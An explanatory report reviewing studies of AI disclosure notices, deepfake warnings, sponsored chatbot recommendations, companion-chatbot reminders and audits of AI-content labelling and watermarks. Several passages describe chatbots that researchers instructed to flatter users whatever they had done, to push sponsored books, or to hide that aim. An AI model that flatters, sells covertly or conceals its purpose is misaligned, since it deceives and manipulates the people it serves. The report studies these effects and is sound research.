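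A dishonest company can also lie about its purpose. Daniel's gym could write that its chatbot "helps members find the right plan" when its real task is to stop them leaving. Such a notice might make him less suspicious than no notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want intent disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit, which means someone would have to compare them with the chatbot's instructions.

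Even an honest disclosure can make good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about an economic claim they believed but most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The stronger version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

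The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and the milder one 23%. A message that mentioned bias without saying whom it favoured had a significantly smaller effect. Participants who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, much like those who saw the intent disclosure in the British experiment. But in this experiment the chatbot was correcting mistakes, and among people who had firmly believed the false claim, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger one.

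In both experiments, information about a chatbot's motives or loyalties made people resist it. This protects people only when they should resist the chatbot, and neither experiment shows that a notice helps them tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot that flatters people may not be meant to move them towards any particular position. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. The conflicts were about things such as leaving someone out or interfering in someone else's business. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

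During the eight-turn conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no notice, and the rest saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second warned that "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third, and most severe, added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice again had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither warning significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right, or made them more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because people who have become more sceptical of a chatbot can still accept its version of events.

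The gap between trust and influence may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, and only barely, but the drops were nearly the same size. The data are also compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 in people's belief that they were in the right, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect that mattered.

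The evidence is firmer on making amends, because the most severe warning had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. But all the participants talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show on its own that the flattery influenced them. The evidence for that comes from earlier studies, in which people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict than people who had talked to one that did not flatter them.

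### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

An AI label should matter more for a video than for an argument. The strength of a case for paying student athletes depends on its reasons, whoever wrote it, but a filmed confession is evidence only if the person really made it, so someone who knows it is fake should ignore it.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether deepfake videos still influence people who have been warned about them. In two experiments, Americans watched a fictional council official admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In a third, Britons watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating a burger. Some viewers first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. They also filmed real versions with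 actors, and made a control version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the official's confession.

The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video and warning | Bribe | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
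| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, general warning | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real video, specific warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning considerably reduced the deepfake's influence, but about half the viewers who saw the warning still relied on the video. Even among warned viewers who agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% across the three experiments used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

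Warnings also affected real footage. When the researchers falsely flagged the real bribe video as a deepfake, the share of viewers who found the official guilty fell by 24 percentage points, so a guilty politician could benefit from a false label. The general warning made viewers less certain of guilt for both the real and the fake video, but did not make them significantly more likely to think either was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings about deepfakes.

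Most groups in their experiments had only 34 to 60 people, and the official and the influencer were invented. A viewer could reasonably treat the confession as part of the story, just as people accept what a film shows them about its characters. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments, with 1,250 Britons each. Viewers watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a politician drive away from a car crash. A specific warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. That information and the warning together removed only about half the video's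 effect, compared with viewers who saw no warning and heard that she was a respected doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves a gap in the story, because somebody drove away from the crash and the only suspect comes from the video. If they are right, a warning might work better alongside an alternative explanation that a standard AI label cannot provide, such as news that police had found another driver.

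Deepfakes can also damage the reputations of real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. One deepfake showed the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and another showed the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigration. Viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially those they had previously supported.

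A fact-check after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage had mostly faded within a week. The deepfakes were crude, with voice actors and visual glitches, so the results may not apply to fakes that viewers cannot spot.

Labels on still images have had a modest effect. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, likewise found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

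### Why an AI label changes so little

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation is that people learn nothing new from an AI label. This fits their own experiment, in which nearly everyone had recognised the chatbot, and it would apply to anyone who opens ChatGPT. But it does not explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues. In their unlabelled group, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure. Many readers in the labelled group must therefore have learned something from the label, yet that group found the message just as persuasive.

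For those readers, a better explanation is that arguments persuade whatever their source. If a message gives evidence for a policy, people have no obvious reason to dismiss it when they learn that a machine assembled the evidence. Boissin and colleagues favour this explanation for their own results. It would also explain why labels on images and videos have a stronger effect, since the value of images and videos as evidence depends on where they came from.

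However, people do not ignore the source altogether. In the COVID-19 experiment they gave more weight to someone they thought was human, and in the American experiment they resisted a chatbot they thought favoured the other party. In both cases their response seems to have depended on how neutral they thought the source was. Most people may not regard "AI" as a sign of bias, at least on topics such as student athletes' pay. That could change if AI systems become more closely associated with one political side or with companies that use them to sell things.

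A chatbot's purpose is more relevant to whether people should believe its arguments than the fact that it is an AI. A persuader can state only true facts and still mislead by leaving out the facts on the other side. If Daniel knows only that the gym's chatbot is an AI, that doesn't give him a reason to wonder what it hasn't mentioned. Knowing that it has to keep him as a member does, even if everything it says about his visits is accurate.

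Flattery may depend less on arguments than on feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it makes people surer of themselves by making them feel understood and cared for. The warnings they tested did not change how understood, validated or cared for participants felt. They also cite earlier evidence that flattery between humans can influence people who recognise it as insincere. Similarly, viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos came to feel worse about the politicians even though they doubted the videos. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not vary how warm the chatbot was, so their experiment does not show that warmth caused the influence.

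### Why one notice worked and another did not

The intent disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 0.25 standard deviations, more than the largest reduction in self-belief consistent with the results of the flattery experiment. The difference is probably not just chance, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things.

One likely reason is that the intent disclosure named the position the chatbot would defend, so participants could look for flaws in it from the start of the conversation. The sycophancy warning didn't give them a specific position to argue against. To resist a chatbot that says you were right to leave a friend off the guest list, you have to argue against yourself, which you may not want to do.

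People could also more easily assume that the sycophancy warning applied to someone else. It told them that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they were wrong, but most people who describe a quarrel don't think they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The intent disclosure was harder to dismiss in this way because it told each participant that the chatbot would try to change their own opinion on a particular issue.

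The notices also differed in length and prominence, which may explain some of the difference in their effects. The intent disclosure included the chatbot's instructions, and people had to look at it for ten seconds before the conversation started. The sycophancy warning was a banner of a sentence or two.

The sycophancy warning did not really disclose intent. It said the chatbot might agree with users, when the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side whatever the user had done. A full disclosure would have read more like "This chatbot has been instructed to tell you that you were right." That would warn users that its verdict was decided before they told their story. Neither experiment tested such a disclosure. Most commercial chatbots that flatter people learned to do so in training, so their providers have no such instruction to disclose.

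## Does disclosure change what people do?

Most experiments on persuasion measure opinions, but Daniel's gym wants him to keep paying. People can accept a chatbot's view without acting on it, or follow its advice despite distrusting it. To find out how disclosure affects behaviour, researchers either ask people what they would do or record what they do. It is easy to tell a researcher that you wouldn't share a post, so records of purchases, clicks and sign-ups are usually better evidence. In those records, the effect of a notice ranges from undetectable to a drop in sales of about 80%.

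### Sponsored recommendations from a chatbot

About 23% of US consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025, according to figures cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers tested whether a "Sponsored" label protects shoppers from a chatbot that is trying to sell them something. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. A randomly selected fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

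Some participants used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some of them, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. For others, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose those books. They tested three versions of this persuasive chatbot: one with no notice, one with a warning that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of them, and one that was instructed to hide what it was doing.

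| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot, no notice | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

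The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points, but even then roughly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

Without a notice, only 22% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting, so the difficulty was noticing the bias at all. Even with labels on the screen, the detection score reached only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not infer from them that the chatbot itself was biased.

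After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people persuaded by the chatbot seem to have valued their books about as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels all along. The drop in that group suggests that its members had not fully taken in the labels, since otherwise they should have learned very little from the explanation.

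The result looks less encouraging for disclosure than that of the British experiment, in which disclosing a political chatbot's intent halved its influence. But the people choosing books had less reason to resist, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average and nobody had to pay for one. Someone who wants a thriller and hears about a good one may reasonably not care that a publisher paid for the recommendation. People might care more about a sponsorship label on a laptop that costs €200 more than an equally good one.

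### Sales calls and car reviews

Disclosure had a far larger effect in a field experiment that predates today's chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Either a human or a voice bot made each highly structured call. A bot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%.

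Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Since an undisclosed bot had matched proficient workers, Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in purchases to prejudice against machines rather than to the quality of the call. Disclosure clearly changed what people did, but it did not necessarily help them, because a customer who hangs up on a bot may avoid a bad financial product or miss a good one.

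Disclosure had a weaker effect on customers who had experience with AI, and when it came later in the process. Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the same notice might have less effect today.

Another field experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform had a voice bot call 11,000 drivers. Disclosing at the start of the call that it was a bot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two results are hard to compare, because responding to a call is a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product, and the driver may need the work.

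The researchers also gave the bot interjections and filler words, like the "mm-hmm" in Google's Duplex demonstration. Drivers were then more likely to respond, talked for longer and showed more interest in the job. Results improved even when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot. A company that obeys a disclosure rule can therefore recover some of the lost responses by making its bot sound more human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure but does not limit how human the voice may sound.

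In the largest recent field trial, described in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tested labels on summaries of other buyers' reviews. The trial involved 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. Among people who saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, an "AI-Generated" label raised the rate of dealer appointment requests from 2.5% to 3.0% but cut purchases from 70 to 38, in groups of roughly 22,000 people each.

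Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers found the summary more credible because they expected an AI system to have processed a large number of reviews. On this account, the strengths made the car seem worth a visit, but the weaknesses seemed too serious to ignore when spending about $62,000. Distrust of AI would not explain both results. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 with the label and 85 without).

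These figures come from conference slides and depend on very few purchases. The slides present the lost sales as a cost of disclosure that regulators should consider. They are a cost to the website, but a shopper who decides against an expensive car because of its real weaknesses may be better off.

### Clicking, liking and sharing

On social media, the evidence from stated intentions is mixed. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans real posts with misleading AI-generated images and asked how likely they would be to share or like them. On average, the labels they tested made people slightly less willing to do either. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on willingness to share or like the posts, even though they made people believe the posts less.

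Labels that suggested deception did more to reduce belief. In the first of the two experiments, a label that called the image manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as one that called it AI-generated. People may also share an image for reasons other than believing it, such as finding it funny.

*AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) found a clearer effect in two online experiments, in which 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles. People engaged less with content labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced than with content labelled as human-made, particularly if it was emotional. The content was identical in each case, according to Copenhagen Business School. Later disclosure improved people's emotional response to AI-enhanced content, but not to fully AI-generated content.

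The Instagram experiments may have found a clearer effect than Wittenberg and colleagues did because they compared posts labelled as AI-made with posts labelled as human-made, rather than with unlabelled posts. A human label may increase engagement by itself. Social media platforms rarely label human work, so adding AI labels to a real feed might reduce engagement less than the experiments suggest.

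Evidence from TikTok on whether AI labels reduce engagement is mixed. *Made with AI* found that posts with an AI disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. But *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. Creators usually decide whether to add a label, so labelled posts may differ from unlabelled ones in other ways.

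Advertising gives better evidence, because researchers can run the same advertisement with and without a notice. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes how Ghose, Lee and colleagues compared advertisements made by human experts with versions that AI had modified or created. In their field test, disclosing the use of AI cut the click-through rate by about 31.5%, The Decoder reports. Another set of eight studies, including data from Meta, found a drop of 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. People took the notice as a sign that the advertiser had made little effort and assumed that the product was poor too. An industry study of 900 Americans, reported in TV Technology's *Study*, found that labels did not harm well-made video advertisements, although the industry has an interest in that result.

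The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, uses the 31.5% figure to argue that advertisers should disclose AI only where it could mislead people, according to MediaPost. Otherwise, it says, labels penalise advertisers without protecting anyone. The objection is fair if people wrongly infer that a product is bad because its ad uses an AI-generated picture. But the same figure shows that many people consider the use of AI relevant when deciding whether to click, and leaving out the label keeps that information from them.

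An experiment in which people believed their choice was real found no such drop. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, had 2,870 UK adults read a news article about protests in California and then offered them the publisher's weekly newsletter. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI-generated image, with or without a line stating the image's source. Of the readers who saw the photograph without a source line, 36.5% signed up, compared with between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other three groups. Neither the AI image nor the label had a detectable effect.

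### Reminders in companion chatbots

Ruth knows that her companion app is not a person. New York's law would still require the app to remind her of this during long conversations. The reminder would help her only if it made her use or depend on the app less.

Whether reminders do this is still an open question. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, have urged researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026). The nearest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which warnings about flattery, but not a plain AI notice, made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. But those people had talked to it only once and had not formed the attachment that worries lawmakers.

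Reminders that a chatbot is software may do little. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users in long relationships with chatbots who know that the software is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. A user can know that her companion is software, for example, and still feel that it will miss her. Reminding her that it is software gives her no new reason to stop feeling that way.

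In an opinion article summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may increase the distress of people who are already isolated, because someone with nobody else to talk to may find it painful to hear that her companion isn't real. They also worry that people will confide more when they remember that no human is listening. WUWM (2026) reports that what people tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection it would have if they told a doctor or a lawyer. Neither argument is based on a test of the legally required reminders. Both researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if developers word and time them carefully.

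The case for accepting some distress depends on how companion chatbots affect lonely people in the long run. Hedrih (2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots for companionship, and using them may then have made the loneliness worse. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which first-year students who texted every day with a chatbot built to act like an ideal friend became no less lonely, while students paired with a random fellow student became less lonely. A reminder that gave Ruth a bad evening might be worth it if it led her to call her sister instead, but probably not if she just closed the app and sat alone.

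An interruption might also work without any message about what the chatbot is. California's SB 243 requires reminders that tell minors to take a break, and a pause could end a long session even for a child who has never mistaken the chatbot for a person. Lawmakers could require a pause without requiring disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, although nobody seems to have tested whether that would reduce dependence.

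### Side effects of labels

A label can also push people's judgements in the wrong direction. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate eight social media posts about topics such as heart health and food that may cause cancer. GPT-4 had written the posts from material on a fact-checking site; four were accurate and four repeated false rumours. Each post appeared at random either with no label or under a red notice saying its content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice made the true posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible.

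The result suggests that readers used the label as a substitute for checking the content, whereas Lin and Zhang had expected it to make them check more carefully. The label may also have made readers less certain in general. The researchers had chosen true posts that people found believable and false posts that they found hard to believe, so any extra uncertainty would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle. The posts also lacked usernames, likes and comments, which readers would normally take into account. Labels do not always make falsehoods more believable. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, they made misleading images less believable.

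Labelling some pictures in a feed as "AI-generated" may also lead viewers to assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in Germany with Instagram-style posts. People who had seen labelled pictures found unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the label's effect on the labelled pictures. It is small for any one picture, but it benefits every unlabelled AI-generated picture.

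*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites several studies in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) write that warnings from fact-checkers have had a similar effect on unmarked stories, even after researchers explained how the warnings worked. However, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite a study of news labels modelled on nutrition labels, in which misinformation without a label gained no credibility.

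Across 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the person or organisation that disclosed it, according to *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). This was mainly because others saw their work as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who thought well of AI.

This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, which Wu and colleagues analyse in a mathematical model of a content platform. In the model, creators who label AI content lose some of their audience's regard. Those who conceal it lose nothing unless the platform detects it, and then they face a penalty and a further loss of trust. Suppose a label costs a video maker 7% of her income and the platform catches one unlabelled video in five. She earns more on average by concealing her use of AI, unless being caught costs her more than 35%. A rule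 that relies on creators to label their own work therefore needs good detection or heavy penalties, or it will put those who comply at a disadvantage.

Disclosure may also make the person disclosing give more biased advice. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

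A company might similarly feel that a notice at the top of the chat entitles it to sell more aggressively. In the book experiment, the labelled chatbot, which was free to promote sponsored books openly, sold them to 56% of people, while the chatbot that had to hide its aim sold them to 41%. This shows that a seller who discloses can still do better than one who has to stay unnoticed. Both chatbots followed fixed instructions, though, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure would make companies sell more aggressively.

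### Does a notice matter most to people who did not know?

The conflicting results would make sense if a notice changed behaviour only when people learned something new from it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave this explanation for their own result with the identity notice, and it would also fit the sales calls. The sales bot that Luo and colleagues studied did as well as a good human seller only when it didn't identify itself, so the notice probably surprised many customers. The notice had less effect on customers with experience of AI, who may have already guessed or may have minded less.

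Ballot and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment gives similar evidence, since a chatbot did better when it was presented as human. However, claiming that a chatbot is human is not quite the same as saying nothing about what it is.

Other experiments suggest that novelty is not the whole explanation. Many readers in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment learned something new from the label, but it did not make the argument less persuasive. Most of the book buyers did not notice the chatbot's bias on their own, so many must have learned of it from the warning, yet more than half still chose a sponsored book.

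The newsletter experiment shows how hard the question is to settle. Almost half the readers thought the picture was AI-generated, whichever picture they had seen. Even when the real photograph carried the photographer's credit, 43% thought it was AI-generated. Those who believed a picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if it was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that people respond to what they believe about an image rather than to how it was made.

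If so, a label should reduce sign-ups by changing what people believe, but the effect would be hard to detect. A label that convinced an extra fifth of readers would lower the sign-up rate by only about 2 percentage points. The researchers also asked about the picture after people had decided whether to sign up for the newsletter. Readers who disliked the article may have been more willing to call its picture fake, in which case that belief did not cause them to refuse.

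New information probably has to matter to the decision as well. A customer on the phone relies on the seller's knowledge and goodwill, and customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment doubted both once they knew the seller was a bot. A reader choosing a free thriller can go by the description, and few people would decide whether to subscribe to a newsletter based on the origin of one photograph. These experiments also differ in country, year and product, so none of this is certain without a study that varies both what people already know and how much the new information matters to their decision.

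For now, the case for an identity notice is strongest when people mistake a bot for a human and rely on its judgement, as on a sales call. Article 50's exception for cases where the bot is obviously a machine fits this evidence fairly well. Daniel can probably tell that his gym's chatbot is a machine, so a notice would matter more if the gym's bot phoned him. Even on the phone, notices may matter less as people come to expect machines there.

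## Do labels get attached, and do people see them?

In most experiments on labels, the researchers put the label on the screen themselves. But for a label to reach a viewer on social media, the AI tool has to mark the file, the mark has to survive copying, the platform has to detect the mark and show a label, and the viewer has to notice it.

In a hypothetical case, a man called Owen uses AI to make a ten-second video of floodwater pouring through a railway station. He makes it as a joke during a storm and posts it. A stranger downloads it, shortens it and posts it on another platform, where a commuter called Priya sees it and wonders whether her train is running.

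### How software recognises AI-made files

Content Credentials are a signed record inside the file. The tool that makes Owen's video writes down that AI generated it, adds a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the right software can check who signed the record and whether the video has changed since. The standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record is metadata, stored separately from the picture, so the video still plays without it. If the record is missing, the video could be a real recording or an AI-made one that has lost its credentials.

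A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID makes changes too slight for people to perceive, and a detector looks for them. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports that OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, while Meta uses its own watermark (EBU, 2026). Heavy compression or editing can make a watermark unreadable. In a July 2026 Reuters analysis cited by the EBU, Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. The public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok mostly recognise only their own company's output, so Priya might have to try several.

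An AI company can also log what its tools produce, for example by storing a fingerprint of every video, and then check files against that log. This can work even if a file no longer has a mark, but an edited copy may not match, and the log covers only that company's tools. Logging everything customers make also raises privacy concerns.

Detection software looks for statistical traces that AI generators tend to leave. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, released in summer 2026, scores each frame and estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic. Software like this works without the cooperation of the company that made the generator, so it could catch a video that nobody marked or logged. But it can miss fakes and flag real footage as synthetic, and the EBU had mixed results with Nvidia's demonstration version. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP also look for other evidence,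 because even tools built by experts make mistakes, according to The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026).

### Does the generator mark the video?

Most of the popular AI tools now mark their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten widely used AI tools in September 2026. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks, and the other two had only a visible watermark.

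Someone who wants to deceive people can instead use an openly released model, which anyone can download and run and which need not apply any mark. If Owen used one, the later steps would depend on detection software or on his honesty.

Companies have been slower to provide the detectors that let people read the marks. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 companies (Indicator, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven did not appear to have a public detector. Of the six that did, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own tool.

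Indicator says the missing detectors appear to break the law. California's rules already applied to tools with at least a million users. But the EU gave existing systems until 2 December to meet its marking requirement, so an unmarked file in September did not necessarily break EU law.

Owen could also label the video himself. Creators have a reason not to, since many expect their audiences to trust them less if they do. In a UNESCO-backed survey of 48 creators, reported in iAfrica's *Two-Thirds of South African Creators Don't Disclose AI Use*, only 33% consistently told their audiences when they had used AI. The sample is small, but the creators who were interviewed gave much the same reason for not disclosing it.

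### What happens when someone copies it?

Even if Owen's tool marks the video and the first platform labels it, the stranger's copy may reach the second platform without a mark that its software can read. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers downloaded their test posts again where the platforms allowed it, and found that the platforms had stripped out most of the original marks. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect, which suggests that watermarks survive reposting better than metadata.

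TikTok was the only platform that consistently added its own signal to the downloaded files. That signal could help the next platform recognise the video, if that platform's software looks for it. EU guidelines on election risks recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it, but a visible label does not automatically follow a downloaded file to another platform.

People can also remove marks deliberately, so a system that relies on marks works better for content whose maker doesn't mind the label than for content meant to deceive.

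### What do platforms label?

The simplest way to test a platform is to upload content known to be AI-made and see whether a label appears. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in March 2026 as *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* tested its 17 files on four platforms, uploading only the videos to YouTube, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

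| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%. Instagram's result was much better than in the earlier test, but its labelling may not have improved that much, because the two tests used different AI tools and the second used very few files, all showing a person walking down a street. The researchers also uploaded each file directly, without the download and editing that Owen's video went through, which should have made the marks easier to find.

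Some failures come from incompatible formats. In March, Meta's tool recorded a picture's AI origin in ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary metadata and LinkedIn only the C2PA record, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). Pinterest read both but did not recognise Google's version of C2PA. IPTC, the standards body behind the photo metadata, recommends that AI tools record the information in both formats. Compatibility can also change. YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the March audit but missed the one OpenAI video in September's.

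*Drowning in AI Slop* examined how often platforms label the AI content that ordinary users post, which test uploads do not show. At the end of August 2026, the researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", plus some about AI. They examined 500 of these by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

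The 33% figure depends on the researchers' ability to recognise deepfakes. Two of them examined each post and initially agreed on 79% to 98% of their main judgements, depending on the question. They settled the rest by discussion. They counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so the most convincing fakes may be missing from the sample. Those fakes might also be the hardest for a platform's software to detect, although a realistic picture would not make a mark in the file any harder to read.

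Labels seem to be even rarer in advertising. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes Resemble AI's audit of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Its software flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-made media, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software and used its own detector, so false alarms may have inflated the total. Many of the ads may also not have needed a label, because the EU's disclosure duty for advertisers covers deepfakes, not every use of AI. But about 70% of the flagged media looked designed to pass as real, so this limit probably doesn't explain why almost none of the flagged files were labelled.

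### What platforms promise and report

Written policies explain some of the variation. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Of the 40 platforms, 27 addressed AI-generated content, 18 covered disclosure or labels, and 13 said they labelled such content automatically. Nine described looking for marks in the file, and five described using software that analyses the content itself. A platform that only looks for marks is unlikely to recognise the stranger's copy of the flood video once it has lost them.

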